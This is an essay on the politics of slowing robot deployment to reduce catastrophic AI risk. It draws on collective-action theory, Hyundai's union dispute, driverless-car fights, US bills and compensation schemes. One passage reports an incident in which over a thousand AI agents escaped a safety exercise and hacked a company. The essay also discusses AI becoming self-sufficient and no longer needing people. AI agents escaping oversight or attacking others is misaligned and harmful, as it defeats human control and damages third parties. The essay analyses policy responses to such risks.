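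Suppose a cap on humanoids would cost a robot maker ¥10 billion, and a ¥100 million lobbying campaign would lower the chance of the cap by five percentage points. The campaign is worth ¥500 million to the firm, so the firm runs it. Now suppose the cap would cost a family caregiver ¥1 million in lost time. If she spent a Saturday writing to politicians, she would have a one-in-a-million chance of changing the outcome, so she could expect to gain ¥1, far less than her Saturday is worth to her. A million caregivers like her would lose ¥1 trillion in total, a hundred times as much as the firm, but none would have a selfish reason to write.

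Large groups do sometimes organise, which Olson attributes to benefits that only members receive. AARP gives its members discounts and access to insurance, and unions represent members in disputes with their employers. People also campaign because they are angry or think it is right, which Olson's theory explains less well.

In *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), the political scientist James Q. Wilson sorted policies into four kinds by whether their costs and benefits are concentrated (large for each of a few people) or diffuse (small for each of many people).

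| | Concentrated costs | Diffuse costs |
|---|---|---|
| **Concentrated benefits** | Interest-group politics: organised groups fight each other | Client politics: a small group usually gets its way |
| **Diffuse benefits** | Entrepreneurial politics: the policy passes only if somebody rouses the public | Majoritarian politics: parties compete for votes on the issue |

Limiting robots for AI safety seems to be a case of entrepreneurial politics. Robot makers would bear a concentrated cost and the whole world would share the benefit, so the limit would need a champion, such as a popular senator or a campaign group.

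### Who would fight and who would stay at home

| Group | What restraint would mean for them | How well organised they are |
|---|---|---|
| Robot makers and investors | A large loss for each firm | Very well |
| Frail people and family caregivers | A large loss for each, once useful robots exist | Poorly |
| Taxpayers and people who pay care premiums | A small loss for each | Hardly at all |
| Workers whom robots would replace | A large gain for each | Well, where they have a union |
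| Everyone alive, and people not yet born | A lower risk of catastrophe | A few campaign groups |

Robot makers are already organised in Washington. *Bills introduced to strengthen U.S. robotics competitiveness, humanoid security* (Demaitre, 2026) describes a trade association that campaigns for a national robotics strategy, a new industry partnership that met members of Congress, and a revived Congressional Robotics Caucus. Boston Dynamics, which makes the Atlas humanoid, has a vice president for government relations, who showed the caucus a walking robot in December 2025.

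Unlike most diffuse benefits, the gain in safety could be large for each person. At the American figure of $10 million per life, cutting a person's risk of death by 0.1 percentage points is worth $10,000. Most people would lose far less than that from more expensive care. But nobody would feel the gain, and future generations cannot vote for it.

Wilson's scheme is harder to apply when robots threaten workers' jobs. In a unionised car plant or port, slowing robots would set one organised group against another. This is interest-group politics, and either side might win. In nursing homes, neither side has much of a lobby, because care workers would gain little from slower robots, and the frail people and relatives who would lose are poorly organised. A law slowing robots could therefore be hard fought in car plants and ports but barely noticed in nursing homes.

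### One and a half per cent of the benefit

Countries face a version of Olson's problem too. Suppose one country's restraint is worth *B* to the whole world. The country receives a share *s* of that benefit and pays the whole cost *C*. If it considers only its own interests, it acts alone only if

*s* × *B* > *C*.

Japan has about 122 million of the world's 8.3 billion people, or 1.5%. If everyone benefits equally from Japan's restraint, the total benefit must be at least 67 times Japan's cost for Japan to break even.

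Diffuse benefits are a severe problem for climate policy. In 2023 the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that a tonne of carbon dioxide does about $190 of damage worldwide. If Japan suffers 1.5% of that damage, self-interest justifies spending no more than $2.85 to avoid emitting the tonne.

A catastrophe that could kill everyone is different, because even 1.5% of the benefit is enormous. Suppose Japan values each life at ¥300 million, well below the American figure. Lowering the risk by 0.1 percentage points is then worth about ¥37 trillion to Japan alone:

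0.001 × 122 million × ¥300 million = ¥36.6 trillion.

Once capable robots were ready, delaying them by a year might cost Japan about ¥790 billion in caregivers' lost productivity. A broader limit that also held back factories might cost 1% of national income, or roughly ¥6 trillion. Both amounts are far below ¥37 trillion.

But Japan may be unable to lower the risk on its own. According to the International Federation of Robotics, Japan installed about 8% of the world's new industrial robots in 2024, while China installed 54%. If restraint by every country would lower the risk by 0.1 points, how much of that reduction Japan could achieve alone would depend on where the danger comes from.

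| What Japan does | Fall in risk | Value to Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Restrains robots along with every other country | 0.1 points | ¥37 trillion |
| Acts alone, if the danger grows with the world's total number of robots | 0.008 points | ¥2.9 trillion |
| Acts alone, if the danger comes from whichever country is least careful | None | Nothing |

In the middle row, acting alone is worthwhile at a cost of ¥790 billion but not at ¥6 trillion. In the last row, it is never worthwhile. Economists call this a weakest-link problem because everyone's protection depends on the country that does least. Smallpox, for example, would have survived if a single country had failed to eliminate it.

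Ajeya Cotra's argument about self-sufficient AI suggests that robots are closer to the weakest-link case. An AI that could run mines, chip plants and robot factories in one country would no longer need people anywhere. A Japanese limit on robots might make things worse if it drove robot makers to a country with weaker rules.

Japan has some influence beyond its borders because its firms are leading suppliers of the precision gears in robots' joints. Restricting exports of these gears could slow foreign robot makers for a while, though Chinese gear makers would take the orders.

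Restraint is more achievable in the weakest-link case than it sounds, because few countries could build a self-sufficient robot economy soon. An agreement might need only China, the United States and a handful of others. China and the United States together have about a fifth of the world's people, so each would receive a much larger share of the benefit than Japan. Neither could assume that its restraint made no difference. Olson's point that small groups cooperate more easily than large ones applies to governments as well as firms.

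### Smog, ozone and carbon

Laws with concentrated costs and diffuse benefits have sometimes passed. In 1970 the US Senate passed the Clean Air Act by 73 votes to none. The act required carmakers to cut several pollutants by 90% within about five years, so a few large companies faced the cost of a benefit shared by everyone who breathed city air. Congress and regulators later postponed the deadlines.

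Wilson's theory explains this through the work of people who roused the public. About 20 million Americans took part in the first Earth Day that April. Senator Edmund Muskie and President Richard Nixon, likely rivals in the next election, competed to look tougher on pollution, and a team working for the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader attacked Muskie as too soft on industry. It also helped that people could see and smell the smog, and that few noticed they were paying for cleaner engines in the price of a new car.

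The 1987 Montreal Protocol, a treaty to cut the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, also had to overcome the problem between countries, but its benefits were unusually large relative to its costs. *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, reports official American estimates that cutting the chemicals would cost the United States $21 billion. The country would gain about $1.4 trillion if it acted alone, or about 65 times the cost, and $3.6 trillion if others joined.

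Industry resisted the Montreal Protocol less than Olson's theory might suggest. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, earned only about 2% of its revenue from them and expected to sell the substitutes. The treaty also restricted trade with countries that stayed out, so those countries could not easily take over the business.

Carbon pricing has been harder to pass and to keep. The US House of Representatives passed a national trading scheme by 219 votes to 212 in 2009, but the Senate never voted on it. Australia introduced a carbon price in 2012 and repealed it two years later. Canada ended its carbon charge on consumers in April 2025, although it had been sending households rebates. Still, the World Bank calculated in 2025 that carbon taxes and trading schemes covered about 28% of the world's emissions. Charges on power stations and heavy industry have generally been easier to keep than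 charges that drivers see when they fill up.

| | Clean air law | Ozone treaty | Carbon pricing | Slowing robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can people see the harm? | Yes | Yes, in images of the ozone hole | Partly | Not yet |
| Can people see the cost? | Hardly | Hardly | Yes, on fuel bills | Hardly, until robots are common |
| Is there a substitute? | Cleaner engines | Other chemicals | Often a costly one | Human workers, who are scarce in aging societies |
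| Does acting alone pay? | Yes, because the smog is local | Yes, for the United States | Rarely | Only if it lowers the risk |

Limits on robots have the best political prospects when their costs are hidden. Until robots are common, the costs of a limit would be less like those of a petrol tax, which drivers see whenever they fill up, and more like those of an engine standard, which are included in the price of a car.

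The lack of a good substitute is a serious weakness. DuPont could sell another chemical in place of CFCs, but a nursing home that cannot find workers has no substitute for a robot. The danger is also hard to picture, though an accident could change that, as the ozone hole did after scientists reported it in 1985. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that when Senator Sanders proposed the ban in September 2026, he cited an attack in which over a thousand OpenAI agents escaped a safety exercise and hacked the firm Hugging Face. That incident involved software, so it gives people a reason to fear AI but not robots.

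### Governments that want more robots

The governments of aging countries in East Asia are promoting robots. Japan wants 10 million AI robots by 2040, when its population may be almost 11 million smaller (Udinmwen, 2026, *Japan desperately wants 10 million AI robots by 2040*). Chinese authorities have encouraged technology in elder care for nearly a decade, and an official document from December 2024 called for humanoid robots as part of expanding care services.

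Elder care may be more a justification for state support of robots than its cause. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China’s Industrial Policy Drives Boom in Eldercare Robots* notes that China's 2015 manufacturing plan promoted robots without mentioning population aging. In 2023, Chinese ministries told officials to support humanoids as the next great industry after computers and electric vehicles, and humanoids appeared in elder-care plans only after that. The article describes the same pattern in Japan, where a 2007 innovation programme led to large state investments in healthcare robots. Japan and South Korea both still had to bring in growing numbers of migrant care workers.

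This looks like client politics. Manufacturers receive large benefits, taxpayers each pay a little, and the publicly stated reason is helping frail people. If that is right, evidence that a limit would barely harm older people would not persuade these governments, because they would still want the factories and exports.

Individual firms face the same problem as Japan. A firm that slowed down alone would lose sales to its rivals and make the world hardly any safer. Elon Musk said in 2025 that he would "certainly slow down AI and robotics" if he could, but Tesla, which he runs, announced in early 2026 that it was converting a California car factory to build humanoid robots.

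### What Hyundai's workers settled for

Hyundai Motor, which owns Boston Dynamics, plans to put Atlas humanoids to work at its plant in the US state of Georgia from 2028 and in other factories later. Its South Korean union objected, and in June 2026 more than 86% of the roughly 40,000 members voted to authorise a strike, according to *Hyundai Motor union set to leverage strike against Atlas robot deployment* (Lee, 2026). The union demanded guarantees on jobs and working conditions, as well as a veto over the robots, according to *Hyundai robot strike* (Stan, 2026).

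Hyundai Motor's union had plenty of bargaining strength. It struck for a total of 60 hours, including its first full-day walkout in ten years. Hyundai lost production of about 55,200 vehicles and more than 2.3 trillion won in sales, according to The Korea Times' *Hyundai Motor, labor union tentatively reach wage deal* (2026).

In August the two sides agreed to raise members' pay by 100,000 won a month and give them a bonus of more than four months' salary, plus a payment of 12.5 million won. Carscoops' *Hyundai Settles With Striking Workers Worried Robots Will Take Their Jobs* (2026) adds that the company reportedly promised 200 new production jobs in 2027 and 300 in 2028. Hyundai also agreed to share information about its robotics projects, but none of these reports mentions a union veto. The company announced that both sides considered robotics essential to its survival.

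Of the 31,166 members who voted, 61.55% accepted the deal, which was worth about 41 million won per worker, according to 헤럴드경제's *현대차 노사, 올해 임협 최종 타결…찬성 62%로 잠정합의안 가결* (2026). In October, The Korea Daily's *Atlas Humanoid Robot* (2026) described Hyundai training Atlas for work at the Georgia plant.

Robots may never have been the main issue. Darth Sahara (2026), in *Hyundai заявила, что внедрение гуманоидных роботов не связано с бастующими рабочими*, reported that Hyundai insisted in July that the union's demands concerned pay and conditions, though the company had an obvious interest in playing down the dispute over robots. Pearl (2026), in *A South Korean Labor Union Is in Revolt Over Robots*, argued that month that the union wanted to soften the robots' effect on its members and did not expect to keep the robots out. The settlement fits that reading. Also, the first robots will work in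 another country, where a strike in South Korea has less effect.

### Ports and driverless cars

Dockworkers on the American east and Gulf coasts won more control over machines. Their union, the International Longshoremen's Association, closed ports from Maine to Texas for three days in October 2024. The contract its members approved in February 2025, which runs until 2030, keeps a ban on fully automated terminals and ties new semi-automated cranes to guaranteed jobs. Dockworkers have more leverage than most people because a port cannot move to a cheaper country, and closing one for a few days disrupts thousands of businesses.

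Drivers have also had political success against driverless cars. In 2026 the governor of Massachusetts dropped a provision that would have legalised driverless ride services such as Waymo, after opposition from a new union that represents more than 70,000 app drivers. *Thousands of Angry Drivers Forced Massachusetts to Abandon Permit for Driverless Cars* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes the transport consultant Mark Fagan, who calls unions "a pretty substantial voting bloc". In Illinois, a bill on driverless cars stalled as drivers warned of job losses, according to *Waymo cars map Chicago while AV bill stalls* (Shepherd, 2026).

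These drivers had an advantage over Hyundai's workers because the companies in Massachusetts needed a change in the law, so the union only had to persuade politicians to do nothing. Hyundai didn't need a change in the law and could wait until its workers wanted their wages again. If nobody could use general-purpose robots without a licence, unions and safety advocates would have the same advantage as the drivers.

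Regulators do not always adopt the rules unions want. California now lets companies seek permits for driverless heavy trucks, and the Teamsters, a union that represents many truck drivers, sued the state over the rules in August 2026, according to CBS News' *Teamsters sue California DMV over driverless truck rules*. DiFeliciantonio (2026), in *Teamsters sue California over self-driving truck rules*, expects the dispute to leave California's next governor caught between labour and the technology industry.

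*DC Ties Robotaxis to Rideshare Drivers’ Right to Organize* (Rogers, 2026) describes a possible compromise in a Washington, DC, bill. The bill would allow robotaxis but cap each operator at 200 vehicles, and it would give ride-share drivers the right to organise. It would also help disabled passengers, who are among the people with most to gain from driverless cars, by setting a deadline for wheelchair-accessible vehicles.

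### Does any of this limit robots for safety?

American politicians have proposed several laws that mention robots or would slow AI.

| Measure | What it would restrict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoid ROBOT Act | Federal purchases of AI humanoids from China and other rivals | National security |
| American Security Robotics Act | Federal purchase and use of Chinese ground robots, including humanoids | Spying and remote control |
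| Massachusetts safety-operator bill | Driverless vehicles with no human operator on board | Jobs and road safety |
| AI Data Center Moratorium Act | New and upgraded AI data centres | Jobs, AI safety and electricity bills |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Superintelligent AI, and advanced AI until rules exist | Catastrophic risk |

None of them limits robots in order to reduce the danger from advanced AI. The American Security Robotics Act, from the Republican senator Tom Cotton and the Democrat Chuck Schumer, may come closest in spirit. The senators worry that someone in China could control the robots remotely, according to KSL's *US lawmakers to introduce bill to ban government use of Chinese robots*. The RAND researchers also fear that hostile people might take over robots, but an AI could take over American robots as well as Chinese ones. The bill would shut foreign rivals out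 of government sales and might encourage American firms to build more robots. One of its supporters said the country must continue to "propel America's robotics superiority".

Existing safety rules for driverless vehicles have a narrower purpose. IBTimes UK's *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (2026) describes fines of up to $10,000 for robotaxis that obstruct emergency crews for more than 30 minutes. Such a rule improves how robots operate without making AI more dependent on people.

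Sanders' two bills come closer to the concerns of AI safety. In March 2026 he introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) in the US Senate. It would halt the construction and upgrading of AI data centres until Congress passed laws that required government approval of AI products before release, ensured that workers shared in the gains from AI and robotics, and stopped new data centres from raising household electricity bills. The bill's findings mention Amazon's reported plans to replace at least 600,000 warehouse workers with robots, but it would not limit the robots themselves.

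The superintelligence bill followed in September, with Representative Greg Casar as co-sponsor. Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, lists prison terms of up to 20 years and a new federal agency but does not mention robots. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) notes that the bill would also ban any system with even one of six "precursor" traits, such as the ability to automate AI research. The article argues that this would outlaw AI already in use, because the sponsors say today's models can automate AI research. Casar has since proposed a narrower bill against AI that repeatedly improves itself.

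The opposition to these bills is what Olson would predict. ITIF (2026), a technology think tank, called the superintelligence ban a "profound mistake" that would sacrifice both medical breakthroughs and lower costs for families. But the industry is divided. Cappelletti's *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that several employees at leading AI companies endorsed the ban, though it gives the bill little chance of passing in the Congress sitting at the time. Local politics may be more promising. More than 100 communities had halted data centres by March, according to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, 2026). But people who live near a data centre worry about their electricity bills, and a humanoid robot in a distant factory gives them no such reason to object.

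### If unions and safety advocates joined forces

Safety advocates have few votes, but unions might give them the political strength they lack. In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle called such alliances "bootleggers and Baptists". Baptists in the American South wanted shops to close on Sundays for moral reasons, and bootleggers wanted the same law because they sold illegal alcohol when the shops were shut. These alliances are good at passing laws, but the partner with money at stake often shapes the details.

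Clean air law provides a warning. In 1977 Congress tightened the rules for new coal power stations, and regulators then required equipment to remove sulphur from the smoke, even at plants that burned naturally cleaner western coal. Eastern mining interests, including the miners' union, wanted this because it took away western coal's advantage. In *Clean Coal/Dirty Air* (1981), Bruce Ackerman and William Hassler argue that the rule cost billions of dollars more than necessary. They add that it could make the air dirtier in some regions, because the expense of new plants gave companies a reason to keep old ones running.

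An alliance over robots could go wrong in a similar way. Unions have most of their members in established workplaces such as ports, car plants and delivery companies. Forethought worries about robots building more robots, which may happen in new factories with few workers and no union. A law that kept humanoids out of old car plants but did not cover the new factories would protect many jobs without making the world much safer.

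The allies could also disagree about how long the limit should last. A safety advocate wants it to last until advanced AI is safe, while a union may be content once its current members have secure jobs. The settlement at Hyundai suggests that a union can readily trade a demand for control over robots for a pay rise. Job guarantees for existing staff also let a firm replace each worker who retires with a robot, so its dependence on people would still fall, but more slowly.

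An alliance can add conditions unrelated to safety, as in the data centre bill, which would require new centres to create union jobs at good wages. Broad demands attract unusual supporters, and Axios notes that Sanders and the right-wing strategist Steve Bannon have both campaigned against data centres. But if the moratorium depended on wages and electricity bills as well as safety, Congress could settle the economic issues and lift it before anyone knew how to control advanced AI.

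Some demands would serve both sides. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Labor unions mobilize to challenge advance of algorithms in workplaces* describes the Massachusetts bill, which would require every autonomous vehicle to carry a person who can intervene. The Teamsters support it for the sake of both jobs and public safety. A similar rule for power stations, mines, chip plants and robot factories would keep skilled people working in the places an AI would need to run without them. It would also preserve the practical knowledge that Alt and colleagues fear people will lose. The rule would have to give operators real work, because an AI does not depend on someone who only watches a screen.

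Such a rule would be costly in countries where those workers are scarce, and employers would object. The Philadelphia Inquirer quotes Rob Atkinson of ITIF, who argues that labour's efforts to limit automation would slow wage and economic growth, and that unions should instead seek better help for displaced workers. That may be good advice for a union concerned only with jobs, but it does not address the argument that AI is safer while it still needs people.

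The allies might also disagree about care. A safety law could leave most care robots unrestricted, but care unions might want it to cover them. Nurses in Oregon have already won a law that forbids AI from using the title "nurse", and the European federation of unions that Samantha Howe works for is sceptical of care robots. Safety advocates would have good reason to resist, because restricting robots in nursing homes would add little protection against AI. It would also make opponents of frail people and their families, who have more public sympathy than robot makers.

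## Could the people who lose be compensated?

A limit that covered useful care robots would leave frail people and their relatives worse off. The government could try to compensate them with money, services or an exemption, either out of fairness or to reduce opposition. These aims can conflict because the people who lose most are not always the ones who can block a law.

### Could pay or does pay

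In 1939 the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed a test for policies that help some people and hurt others. A policy passes if the winners could fully compensate the losers and still be better off, whether or not they actually pay. Under a stricter standard, named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto, a policy passes only if nobody ends up worse off, so the winners usually do have to pay.

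If restraint works, it easily passes the looser test. In the earlier example, Japan would gain about ¥37 trillion from worldwide restraint, far more than the ¥790 billion that a year's delay might cost caregivers and their employers. Compensating them would take about ¥6,500 from each person in the country.

But this gain brings in no money. When a country opens up to trade, exporters earn more, and the state can tax them to help people who lose their jobs. Someone whose chance of dying in a catastrophe has fallen is no richer, and may not believe that anything has changed. The government would have to tax people who notice the tax but not the benefit, so the compensation could easily never be paid.

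Timing is another problem, because a government needs the losers' cooperation before a law passes and much less afterwards, when it may prefer to spend the money on something else. Suppose a minister promises ¥1 million in five years to a caregiver who thinks there is a 40% chance that whoever is in power then will pay. The promise is worth at most ¥400,000 to her, so the minister would have to promise at least ¥2.5 million later to match ¥1 million now.

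Governments can make promises of compensation more believable by paying before the limit takes effect, or by giving each person a legal right to the money. They could also write the law so that the limit lapses if the payments stop. Safety advocates might dislike this, because a budget crisis could then end the limit.

### More money for nursing homes

The obvious compensation for frail people is more human care. Germany's care services employ 1.3 million people, according to the German health ministry's draft law to reform care insurance, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Neuordnung der Pflegeversicherung* (2026). Raising each worker's pay by €100 a month would cost about €1.6 billion a year, before employers' social contributions.

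Germany has already tried something similar. Since September 2022 it has required care providers to pay wages at the level of collective agreements. To protect nursing home residents from higher bills, its long-term care insurance also began that year to cover part of the care costs that residents would otherwise pay themselves. It now covers 15% of those costs in a resident's first year, rising in steps to 75% after three years.

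Insurance spending on residential care rose from €14.7 billion in 2021 to €19.8 billion in 2023, according to the Bundesgesundheitsministerium's *Zahlen und Fakten zur Pflegeversicherung* (2025). The number of residents it supported hardly changed, at about 703,000, and the number of permanent nursing homes fell slightly. The extra money spared residents larger bills, but it was not designed to create places, and people waiting for one gained little from it.

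### German pension credits for caregivers

Relatives who provide care in Germany can build up a pension as if they were earning a wage. The country's care insurance pays contributions for anyone who spends at least ten hours a week, spread over two or more days, looking after a person whose need for care is rated two or higher on a five-level scale. Caregivers don't qualify if they work more than 30 hours a week in a job or already draw a full old-age pension.

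The contributions depend on how much help the person needs and on whether the family takes cash, professional services or a mixture. These were the rates in 2025:

| Level of need | Monthly contribution, cash only | Extra monthly pension per year of care, cash only | Extra monthly pension per year of care, services only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | €188 | €9.45 | €6.61 |
| 3 | €300 | €15.05 | €10.53 |
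| 4 | €488 | €24.50 | €17.15 |
| 5 | €697 | €34.99 | €24.50 |

A year of work at average pay earned €39.32 of monthly pension at the time. A daughter who gives up an average job to look after her mother at level 3 therefore gets back less than two-fifths of the pension she would have earned. Diakonie (2020), a Protestant welfare organisation, warned that people who spend many years on care can still face considerable pension losses.

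The insurance paid contributions for 419,000 caregivers in 2016 and 1.53 million in 2023, when the contributions cost €3.6 billion, or about €2,300 per caregiver. Much of the growth followed a 2017 reform that widened the definition of care needs and lowered the minimum hours of care. Even so, at the end of 2023 only about three caregivers had credits for every ten people at home with a high enough level of need. Many other caregivers had probably retired or worked too many hours in their jobs to qualify.

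The rules also push women towards providing the care themselves. The credit is highest when the family uses no professional help, and a daughter who increases her paid work from 30 hours a week to 32 loses it completely. Families can also take the cash benefit of €347 to €990 a month instead of services worth more than twice as much. In 2023, 87% of recipients of home care benefits took cash, perhaps because they preferred family care or because no one was available to provide the services.

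Employees can take up to ten days off to arrange care at short notice and receive 90% of their lost net pay. This helps in an emergency but does little for a daughter whose mother needs help for six years.

In 2026 the German government nearly cut the pension credits. It expected care insurance to run a deficit of more than €7.6 billion in 2027 without reform, and its draft law would have cut the pension contributions by 30%. Five years of care at level 3 would then have earned about €53 a month instead of €75. BAGSO, the federation of German seniors' organisations, called the draft a massive programme of cuts. By August, the leaders of three eastern states and politicians from Bavaria's governing party were demanding changes to the reforms, according to n-tv's *Auch CSU-Politiker murren über geplante Reformen* (2026).

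The health minister, Carsten Linnemann, said he did not want a law that cut caregivers' pensions, and the cabinet approved a revised bill on 30 September (Lada-Klein, *Pflegereform beschlossen*, 2026). The coalition softened the bill again on 4 December (Stuttgarter Zeitung, *Kompromiss zur Pflegeversicherung*, 2026). Caregivers are hard to organise, but they already had this benefit, and politicians from the governing parties were willing to defend it. A payment that nobody has yet received would have fewer defenders.

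To fill the gap, the September bill raises the extra contribution from childless employees from 0.6% to 0.9% of pay in 2027 and keeps the general rate at 3.6%, according to Deutsches Ärzteblatt's *Bundesregierung einigt sich auf ein Pflegegesetz* (2026). A childless 28-year-old who earns €3,000 a month would pay €9 more a month. Compensating one group that would lose from slower robots can easily raise another group's costs.

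### Taxes instead of contributions

To protect young workers, a government could pay for care from general taxes, which retired people and owners of capital also pay. Germany's employers' federation, the BDA, also wants relief for contributors. In *Ausgabenwachstum der Pflegeversicherung stärker begrenzen* (2026), it asks for tighter limits on spending and no new burdens on them.

In 2022 Germany began paying €1 billion a year from the federal budget into its care insurance, about a sixtieth of the scheme's income. It suspended the payment for 2024 to 2027 to save money, so young workers who had counted on taxpayers to share the cost got two years of help.

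In Japan, where people under 40 pay no care premiums, shifting care costs from premiums to taxes would help people in their fifties but make people in their twenties pay more. To help the youngest workers, a government would have to choose a tax that falls mainly on others, such as a tax on inheritances or robot makers' profits.

The safety benefits of restraint would be worldwide, so other countries could in principle contribute to the compensation. This has worked for the ozone layer. Since 1991, richer countries have paid roughly $4 billion into a fund that covers the extra costs to developing countries of giving up ozone-destroying chemicals. But a similar appeal by Ecuador failed. In 2007 it offered to leave the oil under part of Yasuní national park in the ground if the world paid it $3.6 billion. By 2013 it had received only about $13 million, and its president gave up the plan. The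 ozone fund had a treaty behind it and paid for specific projects, while Ecuador relied on goodwill. Japan, Germany and South Korea are rich, so other countries would probably expect them to pay into a fund for robots, not draw from it.

### Do payments win votes?

The most encouraging evidence comes from Spanish coal country. In October 2018, after six weeks of talks with unions and mining companies, Spain's Socialist government agreed to close 28 mines by the end of 2019. Miners over 48, or with 25 years of service, could retire early. Younger ones got €10,000, another 35 days' pay for each year they had worked, and access to retraining. The package, including investment in mining towns, came to €250 million over nine years.

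*How to Get Coal Country to Vote for Climate Policy* (Bolet, Green and González-Eguino, 2023) compared 108 mining municipalities with 416 others in the same three provinces. The Socialists gained votes in both groups in the April 2019 election, but their share rose by about 1.8 percentage points more in the mining areas. Studies of other local job losses usually find that the governing party loses votes.

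The mines had poor prospects even without the agreement, because European rules required uncompetitive mines that took state aid to close by the end of 2018. Miners may have compared the agreement with closure on worse terms. Voters were also responding to a promise, since the election came before the closure deadline and before the government had spent most of the money. Bolet and colleagues think people believed the promise because the unions supported the agreement and held local meetings to explain it. The agreement was also law by the election.

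In Milan, compensation may have prevented a backlash among the people who received it. When the city banned older, more polluting cars from most of its area, their owners lost a median of €3,750 and became more likely to vote for Lega, a right-wing party that opposed the ban, according to Colantone, Di Lonardo and colleagues (2024). Owners who received money from the city were no more likely to switch to Lega than people whose cars were still allowed. But owners had to apply for the money, so those who got it may have differed in other ways, and the survey did not record whether they got it before the election. *What the Eighteen-Point Green Backlash Measures* (2026), an online replication, reproduces the published results but argues that a more conventional comparison would reduce the main estimate of the backlash from 18 points to about 8.

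Carbon rebates in Canada and Switzerland did much less to win support. Canada introduced a federal carbon charge in 2019 and returned the money to households as an income tax credit, which left about 80% of them better off. In a survey of the same people, repeated five times between February 2019 and May 2020, support for the charge hardly changed in Ontario and rose by about five points in Saskatchewan, to 32%. Just after the rebates went out, only 55% of people in Ontario knew they had received one. On average, people there guessed that the rebate was Can$149, when the true figure was Can$217.

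Showing people their true rebate did not change their support for the charge. Researchers gave about half of 605 Canadians a mock tax return with their household's rebate on it. Those who saw the amount became more likely to think they were losing money overall, especially if they supported the Conservatives, who opposed the charge.

In 2019, Swiss residents each received a discount of 5.35 francs a month on their health insurance, and 85% did not know about it. When researchers asked some of them to look it up, support for the existing tax rose by about a fifth of a standard deviation, but support for a higher tax did not.

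France tried to raise its fuel tax without returning most of the money to drivers. In late 2018, protesters in yellow vests blocked roads across the country, and President Macron dropped the planned increase. Many of the protesters were workers in rural and semi-urban areas who depended on their cars.

Spain's payments differed from the rebates in ways that probably mattered. People could see them, they came when the mines closed rather than years later, and part of the money went to the towns where the miners lived. Bolet and colleagues cite research suggesting that people in coal regions prefer spending on the whole community to payments for affected workers alone, and that cash can look like a bribe. Spain also spent much more per person, about €149,000 for each of the 1,677 people who would lose their jobs, while an average Ontario household got about Can$217 a year. Giving each of Japan's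 6.29 million family caregivers as much as Spain spent per miner would cost more than €900 billion.

For caregivers, a new day centre in the town would come closest to the Spanish model, if it opened before a limit on robots began and a group that families trusted had helped plan it. Compensation has limits even then. Caló's *When the Green Transition Climate Policy Fuels Backlash* summarises German research which found that economic insecurity was not the main reason workers in polluting industries turned to the far right. Some relatives may likewise resent a government for deciding what help they can have, whatever it pays them. A payment labelled as compensation could also draw attention to a loss that most people would otherwise not notice.

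### Money without carers

Money can't make up for missing care if no one is available to provide that care. In 2019 Germany offered nursing homes about €640 million a year to fund 13,000 extra nursing posts. After the first year, homes had filled only a small share of these posts, largely because they could not find trained nurses.

The same happens to families with money to spend. Anyone in Germany who receives care at home can claim up to €131 a month for help such as cleaning or company. About 80% do not use it, and nearly €4 billion a year goes unclaimed, according to Pflegewächter. The group opposes cuts to the allowance and cites a 2022 study by the social association VdK. Some people do not know about the money, and others cannot find a provider. The insurance also pays up to €1,854 a year for short stays in a home while a relative rests. But the number of homes offering these stays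 fell from 1,674 in 2015 to 1,124 in 2023, while the number of people receiving care benefits almost doubled. Part of that fall may be due to changes in how homes are classified.

Higher pay can attract workers, but perhaps not many. The hypothetical town could fill its 60 missing hours for ¥248,000 a day if each 1% rise in pay brought in 1% more hours. If each 1% brought in only 0.3% more, pay would have to rise by 22% and the cost would reach about ¥547,000 a day. If the new staff came from the next town, that town would have the shortage. The country as a whole gains hours only when people come from abroad or from outside care, work longer or stay in the job instead of leaving.

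Relieving relatives may be easier, because one worker can look after several people at once. A carer who spends seven hours in one person's home frees one relative for seven hours. In a day centre with five visitors per worker, the same shift frees relatives for a total of 35 hours. Germany has expanded this kind of service, from 3,880 providers of day and night care in 2015 to 6,208 in 2023. But day centres cannot help people who are too ill to leave the house or who need lifting at night.

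### Letting care robots through

The most direct compensation is to exempt care robots from the limit. Frail people would then get help instead of money to look for it. The exemption would need no tax and no extra workers. Frail people would not have to trust a later government to pay them, although it could still withdraw the exemption.

Exempting care robots would also change who opposes restraint. Nursing homes, families and older voters would have little reason to fight the law, and robot makers could no longer use their best argument, that restraint would leave older people without help when they fall at home. Some makers might even accept the law if the care market were large enough. But care unions that wanted protection from robots might lose interest in the law, and dockworkers might ask why their jobs deserved more or less protection from machines than nurses' jobs.

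Exempting bed sensors and hoists would give up almost no safety, and rules like RAND's would largely spare them anyway. Humanoids are harder to exempt safely, because one that can dress a patient can probably also carry parts in a factory, so someone could buy it for a nursing home and use it elsewhere. Japan has 5.73 million users of care insurance, and providing one humanoid for each would take more robots than the roughly 4.7 million industrial robots now working worldwide. The factories that built them could later supply other buyers, which is close to what Forethought fears.

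Other industries would also ask for exemptions. Farms, hospitals and builders in aging countries are short of workers too, and each could point out that its robots add little to the danger. Germany's care reform shows how exemptions multiply. From 2028 it would charge an extra contribution for spouses who are now insured for free, but it would exempt pensioners, caregivers, certain parents of small children and people unable to work.

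Canada's experience was worse. In October 2023 its government suspended the carbon charge on heating oil for three years, which mostly helped the Atlantic provinces. Saskatchewan, where most homes burn natural gas, demanded the same exemption, and in January 2024 it stopped collecting the charge on home heating. The heating oil exemption made it harder to justify charging anyone, and the government ended the whole consumer charge by April 2025, though high prices and a change of prime minister also contributed.

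An exemption would be easier to defend if it belonged to the person who needs care rather than to an industry. Japanese towns already assess who qualifies for care insurance, so a law could allow a fixed number of general-purpose robots each year for people at the highest levels of need, and require the insurer to own them. Farms and warehouses would not qualify. The quota would limit the total number of robots, but some frail people would still have to wait, and the government would face pressure to raise the quota before every election.
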